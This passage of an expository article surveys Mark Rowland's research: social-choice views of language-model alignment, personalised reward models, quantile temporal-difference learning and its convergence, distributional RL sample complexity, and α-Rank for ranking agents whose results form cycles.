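In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, the equilibrium without a KL penalty was already known as a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a proof that, among voting rules that use chance, only this one satisfies a version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a fair vote. In one of the paper's experiments, people's preferences among three colours formed a cycle, and a language model trained towards the maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time.

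A different argument for the equilibrium concerns how satisfied people are on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number s sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. For NLHF it is

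(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)

or about 2.5 at s = 5. The guarantee follows from the game. The policy with the highest average value is one of the possible opponents, and the equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons with it, so the equilibrium's own average value can't be too much lower.

Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee less distortion if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose a fifth of people value response a at 1 and all other responses at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and the others at 0.1. At s = 5, the minority nearly always chooses a, and the majority chooses the other response only 62% of the time. Overall, a wins about half its comparisons, as does every other response, so the data give no reason to choose it. Pairwise choices reveal too little about how strongly people feel to show that a has a higher average value (0.2, compared with 0.08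 for each of the others).

RLHF and DPO have a worse guarantee. Without a KL constraint, their worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large. With the constraint, it can grow exponentially in s, because the reward model may be least accurate on the responses the policy can still choose between. The example that shows this exponential growth needs a behaviour policy very different from πref, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

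*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies a weakness in the equilibrium: adding a near-duplicate response can change a maximal lottery, however close the copy is. For example, if 50.1% of people prefer X to Y, the lottery always picks X. But if we add a rewording of X that 50.1% prefer to X, while 50.1% prefer Y to the rewording, the three responses form a cycle and Y's probability jumps from zero to a third. A KL penalty softens such jumps, since win rates this close change the odds between two responses by at most 28% even at τ = 0.008.

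*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets a higher standard for models that can offer several responses. Its target rate for k responses is k/(k + 1), which is a half for one response and two-thirds for two. Some policies reach this target, but sampling repeatedly from the equilibrium doesn't. If people split 51–49 between two responses, every sample would be the majority's choice, although offering both would satisfy everyone.

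### Modelling each person

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 51–49 split to argue against any single policy for everyone. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while choosing answers in proportion to their support disappoints everyone about half the time. The paper's nine authors, including Rowland, propose learning a separate reward function for each person.

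The paper's model gives each response a set of numerical features and computes a person's reward as a weighted sum of them. It learns the features from many raters at once. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, so a few comparisons are enough. The paper's error bound suggests collecting training data from many raters. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many comparisons each one makes, and for a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a newly sampled rater.

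Barreto and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial users, who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After 10 comparisons from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. With 30 comparisons, the personalised model was also better than an ordinary reward model at picking responses the user liked from a pool of up to 40.

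A further test used existing reward models in place of users, and the method matched or beat the non-personalised one in most cases. However, the authors had removed examples on which the reward models largely agreed, a choice that favours personalisation, and they didn't test the method on real individuals.

This approach uses Bradley–Terry scores again, but with separate scores for each person. That is enough in the three-person example, because each person's ranking is consistent and the cycle appears only in the group. A personalised model could give each of the three their first choice. If everyone must receive the same response, the model would still need a rule for choosing it.

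## What has he contributed outside language models?

Most of Rowland's other papers concern agents that take a series of actions and receive a reward after each one. The return is the sum of these rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. Classical reinforcement learning methods predict the average return from each state, called the state's value.

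Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the return distribution, which gives every possible return and its probability, rather than only the average return. A sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same average, but the gamble leaves the agent with nothing half the time.

### Return distributions and risk

The return from a state is the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state. For averages, this gives the Bellman equation, V(x) = E[R + γV(X′)], where x is the current state, R the reward and X′ the next state. The distributional Bellman equation leaves out the averaging:

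G(x) =ᴰ R + γG(X′)

G(x) is the random return from x, and =ᴰ means the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose x pays 1 and leads to the gamble, with γ = 0.9. The return is then 1 or 10 with equal probability. If x led to the sure 5 instead, the return would always be 5.5. The average return is 5.5 in both cases, so the classical equation gives x the same value.

In their textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) treat total reward, or return, as a probability distribution, whereas most accounts work with its expected value. The 384-page book, which MIT Press also offers free online, was the first comprehensive guide to the subject. It covers how to characterise, compute and estimate return distributions and how to make decisions with them, with applications in finance and computational neuroscience. One result is that applying the distributional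 Bellman equation to two different guesses at the return distributions shrinks the largest gap between their percentiles to at most γ times its former size. Because γ, the discount factor, is less than 1, repeating the step brings the guesses together.

Return distributions also let designers account for risk. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that a designer may care about the variance of the return or the chance that it falls below a threshold. Choosing actions for such goals is harder than maximising an average, because the best action can depend on the rewards already collected. For example, an agent that needs a total of 10 should take a sure 5 if it already has 5, but should gamble if it has nothing. The paper cites a method by Li and colleagues that tracks a remaining target as well as the state. In a 2024 paper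 with Harley Wiltzer, Jesse Farebrother and others, Rowland developed algorithms that evaluate return distributions without further training and choose between policies according to risk.

### Learning quantiles

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution exactly, so distributional methods approximate it. Categorical methods fix a grid of possible returns and learn the probability of each, while quantile methods fix the probabilities and learn the corresponding returns. For example, a quantile method might learn the 25% quantile, which is the value that the return falls below a quarter of the time.

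Dabney, Rowland, Bellemare and Munos introduced quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) in 2018. Engineers have since used it in systems that steer stratospheric balloons, grasp objects with robot arms and race simulated cars. For each state, QTD stores m estimates θ₁, …, θₘ of the quantiles at levels qᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m). With m = 2, these are the 25% and 75% quantiles. After the agent moves from x to x′ and collects a reward r, each estimate changes as follows:

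θᵢ(x) ← θᵢ(x) + a(qᵢ − the share of j for which r + γθⱼ(x′) < θᵢ(x))

Here a is the step size, and the values r + γθⱼ(x′) are the targets. If more than a quarter of the targets fall below the 25% estimate, that estimate is too high, so the rule lowers it.

Suppose x gives a reward of 1 and leads to the gamble, whose estimates are already correct at 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the targets are 1 and 10. The current estimates at x are 4 and 6, and a = 0.4. Half the targets lie below 4, so the lower estimate changes by 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.1, to 3.9. Half also lie below 6, so the upper estimate changes by 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = +0.1, to 6.1. Repeated updates move the two estimates towards 1 and 10.

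The size of an error doesn't affect the size of the step. If the gamble's upper estimate were 1,000 instead of 10, both updates would be the same. Classical temporal-difference learning (TD) moves its single estimate a fraction a of the way to r + γV(x′), so the change from 10 to 1,000 would move an estimate of 5 to about 183.

### Proving that QTD converges

This insensitivity makes QTD hard to analyse. In the example, the lower estimate rises by 0.1 when it is at or below 1 and falls by 0.1 when it is a little above 1, so the update jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero.

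Proofs for classical TD rely on an average update that changes smoothly and pulls the estimates towards a single point. Many of them treat learning as a noisy version of a differential equation, which gives the estimates a velocity at every point. For QTD, such an equation may have no solution because the velocity can jump. For example, if the velocities on either side of 1 point towards 1 but the velocity at 1 isn't zero, a path that reaches 1 can neither stay there nor leave. Rowland and colleagues replace the equation with a differential inclusion, which allows a range of velocities at each jump. In this example, the range at 1 includes zero, so the path can stay there.

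The proof compares QTD with quantile dynamic programming, a procedure that knows the environment's probabilities and sets every estimate to the exact quantile of its targets. Each round multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so the procedure settles at a fixed point. Rowland and colleagues then show that the largest gap between the QTD estimates and the nearest fixed point always falls along solutions of the differential inclusion. They also show that the random estimates stay bounded and follow these solutions closely as the steps shrink. QTD therefore converges to the fixed points of quantile dynamic programming with probability 1.

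There can be more than one fixed point. For instance, the median of the gamble can be any number between 0 and 10. In one of the paper's examples, the estimates reached a set of fixed points and then kept moving within it.

The theorem requires rewards to have a finite average, whereas proofs for classical TD typically also require a finite variance. It covers a fixed policy and a separate set of estimates for every state. It doesn't cover the balloon and racing systems, which use neural networks and whose agents also have to choose actions.

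The fixed points only approximate the true quantiles, because each round keeps only m numbers to describe the distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the paper's bound on the average error across quantiles is 50/m. Returns then lie between 0 and 10, so the bound is 0.39 for 128 quantiles, but for two quantiles it is 25, which is larger than any possible error. Two quantiles were too few in a two-state example with rewards of 2 and −1. The method put half the probability on a return of 20, the total from collecting 2 forever, because the upper estimate was learning from itself. The true return is almost certain to be lower. With 100 quantiles, the fit was very close.

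### Estimating the average from quantiles

In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested QTD without a neural network, although researchers have often attributed the success of distributional methods to their effect on neural networks. The tests measured only how well QTD estimated the average return, which it calculates as the mean of its quantile estimates.

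The researchers built nine small environments by combining three kinds of movement between states with three kinds of reward. Movement followed a fixed cycle of 10 states or was random among 20 states, with either few or many possible next states from each. Rewards were fixed or had either normally distributed noise or exponentially distributed noise, which produces more extreme values. The researchers tried 40 step sizes for each method, ran each setting 1,000 times and measured the squared error after 1,000 updates.

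With 128 quantiles, QTD had a lower error than TD in all eight environments that involved chance, including those with fixed rewards and random movement. TD was far better in the ninth, a cycle where nothing was random. A single observation there gives TD an exact target, and TD can move its estimate all the way to it, while QTD has to approach in steps that don't depend on how far away it is. When the researchers gradually added noise to the cycle's rewards, TD kept its advantage at low noise, but QTD's relative performance improved steadily as the noise grew. QTD also gained substantially when the rewards had infinite variance.

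Using too few quantiles makes the estimated average wrong even with unlimited data. For example, if a reward is 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, its average is 1, but a single quantile, the median, gives an estimate of 0. Sixteen quantiles give 1.25, and 128 give about 1.02. In the experiments, QTD with one quantile did worse than TD in several random environments, but 16 quantiles did about as well as 128.

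Bounded steps only partly explain QTD's performance. Rowland and colleagues tested a variant that takes similar steps but learns only the randomness of the next transition, using the average return after that. The variant generally did worse than QTD, and it did worse than TD in several random environments. Its updates often had several times the variance of QTD's, which suggests that learning the whole return distribution steadies the estimates.

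These results come from environments with at most 20 states, and each method used its best step size, which a practitioner wouldn't know in advance. A step size that was too large did less harm to QTD than to TD. But QTD needs m times as much memory and more computation for each update.

### How much data a return distribution needs

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024) proved that estimating the full distribution of returns takes essentially no more data than estimating the average return when a simulator can supply random transitions from any state.

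Estimating average returns to within ε requires at least on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples per state. The paper's algorithm estimates the full return distributions with the same order of samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For distributions, ε limits the area between the true and estimated cumulative probability curves. An earlier guarantee by Zhang and colleagues had (1 − γ)⁴ instead of (1 − γ)³, which means 100 times as many samples at γ = 0.99.

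The algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. It then represents each return distribution on a grid. If a return falls between two grid points, the algorithm splits its probability between them, so with points at 5 and 10, a return of 6 puts 80% of its probability on 5 and 20% on 10. The Bellman equation becomes a system of linear equations, which the algorithm solves directly instead of by repeated updates.

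A finer grid requires more computation but not more samples. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the theorem requires 1,601 grid points per state, and a standard solver's running time grows with the cube of the total number of grid points across all states. Many of the systems of equations contain mostly zeros, which faster solvers can exploit. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm generally beat a quantile method when γ was close to 1 or the grid was fine. The quantile method was generally more accurate with a lower γ and few points, because it can move its points to where the returns fall.

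### Ranking agents when results form a cycle

Rowland has also worked on games between agents, where results can form cycles, as human preferences can. Elo ratings, like reward scores, can't represent these cycles. Nash equilibria can represent them but are hard to compute in general games with many players, and a game may have several. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), which Rowland co-wrote with nine others, instead proposes a ranking based on a model of evolution.

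In the simplest version, everyone in a population of n players uses the same agent. Occasionally one player switches to a different agent at random. Players then copy one another, and are more likely to copy an agent that scores better, until the population is uniform again. The newcomer takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−αd))/(1 − e^(−nαd))

where d is the newcomer's score against the current agent minus the current agent's score against the newcomer. The number α sets how strongly success influences copying. If d = 0, the probability is 1/n. An agent's rank depends on the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run.

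Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. With n = 50 and α = 1, a single C takes over a population of As with probability 18%, as does a single B among Cs. A single A takes over a population of Bs with probability 55%. Takeovers in the other direction almost never happen. The population therefore goes from A to C to B and back to A, and it leaves B about three times as quickly as it leaves the others. Other methods give different answers for the same results:

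| Method | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average win rate against the other two | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Probability in the Nash equilibrium | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| α-Rank, α = 1 | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| α-Rank, very large α | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If each pair played equally often, Elo ratings would follow the average win rate and put A first, even though A usually loses to C. The equilibrium favours C because C is not in the most lopsided match, which is between A and B. At very large α, α-Rank uses only who beats whom, so the three agents tie. None of these rankings is the single correct one, and α-Rank's depends on the α that the user chooses.

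Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to agents for Go, chess, simulated soccer and poker. It also works for more than two players, where it ranks combinations of agents. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations, but that number can be enormous. There are 27 combinations when three players each choose among three agents, and ten billion when ten players each choose among ten. Researchers still use α-Rank, for example in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025).

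### How many matches a ranking needs

The example assumes that the win rates are known, but in practice people estimate them from a limited number of matches. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many are enough. For the version with very large α, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of matches for each combination exceeds

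8M² log(2SK/δ)/Δ²

Here S is the number of combinations, K is the number of players, and payoffs lie between −M and M. Δ is the smallest change in any player's payoff when that player switches agents. If a win counts as ½ and a loss as −½, the three-agent example has M = ½, S = 9, K = 2 and Δ = 0.1. A 90% guarantee then takes about 1,180 matches per combination. Halving Δ would quadruple the number of matches.

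Nobody knows Δ before the matches are played, so the paper also gives an adaptive method. The method keeps a confidence interval for each payoff, stops comparing two payoffs once their intervals no longer overlap, and uses the remaining matches for the unsettled comparisons.

Rowland and colleagues tested these ideas by simulating matches with win rates from random games, a soccer dataset with ten agents and a three-player poker game. Without adaptive sampling, soccer and poker needed on the order of 1,000 matches per combination for a reasonably accurate ranking at finite α. In the random games, the adaptive method with looser confidence intervals needed roughly a tenth as many matches as the stricter versions and still made few errors. In soccer, several of the stricter versions reached the limit of 100,000 matches. Requiring more certainty could even increase errors, because the method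 used most of its matches on a few close comparisons and never reached the rest.

### Solving games

Munos and colleagues cite three earlier papers that Rowland co-wrote on games of imperfect information, in which players can't see everything that matters. One, from 2020 and also led by Munos, is about computing Nash equilibria quickly. Another, published in *Science* in 2022, is about Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces.

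The third, *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), which Julien Pérolat led, deals with learning methods that circle an equilibrium without reaching it. The researchers penalised departures from a reference policy, solved the penalised game, and used the solution as the next reference. They proved that when the solution and the reference coincide, the solution is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

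Nash-MD keeps its reference policy fixed, so in the earlier example, where people prefer A to B 80% of the time, A's probability stops rising at 57%. If each new solution became the reference, A's probability would rise to 65%, then 71%, and eventually approach 100%, the equilibrium without a penalty.
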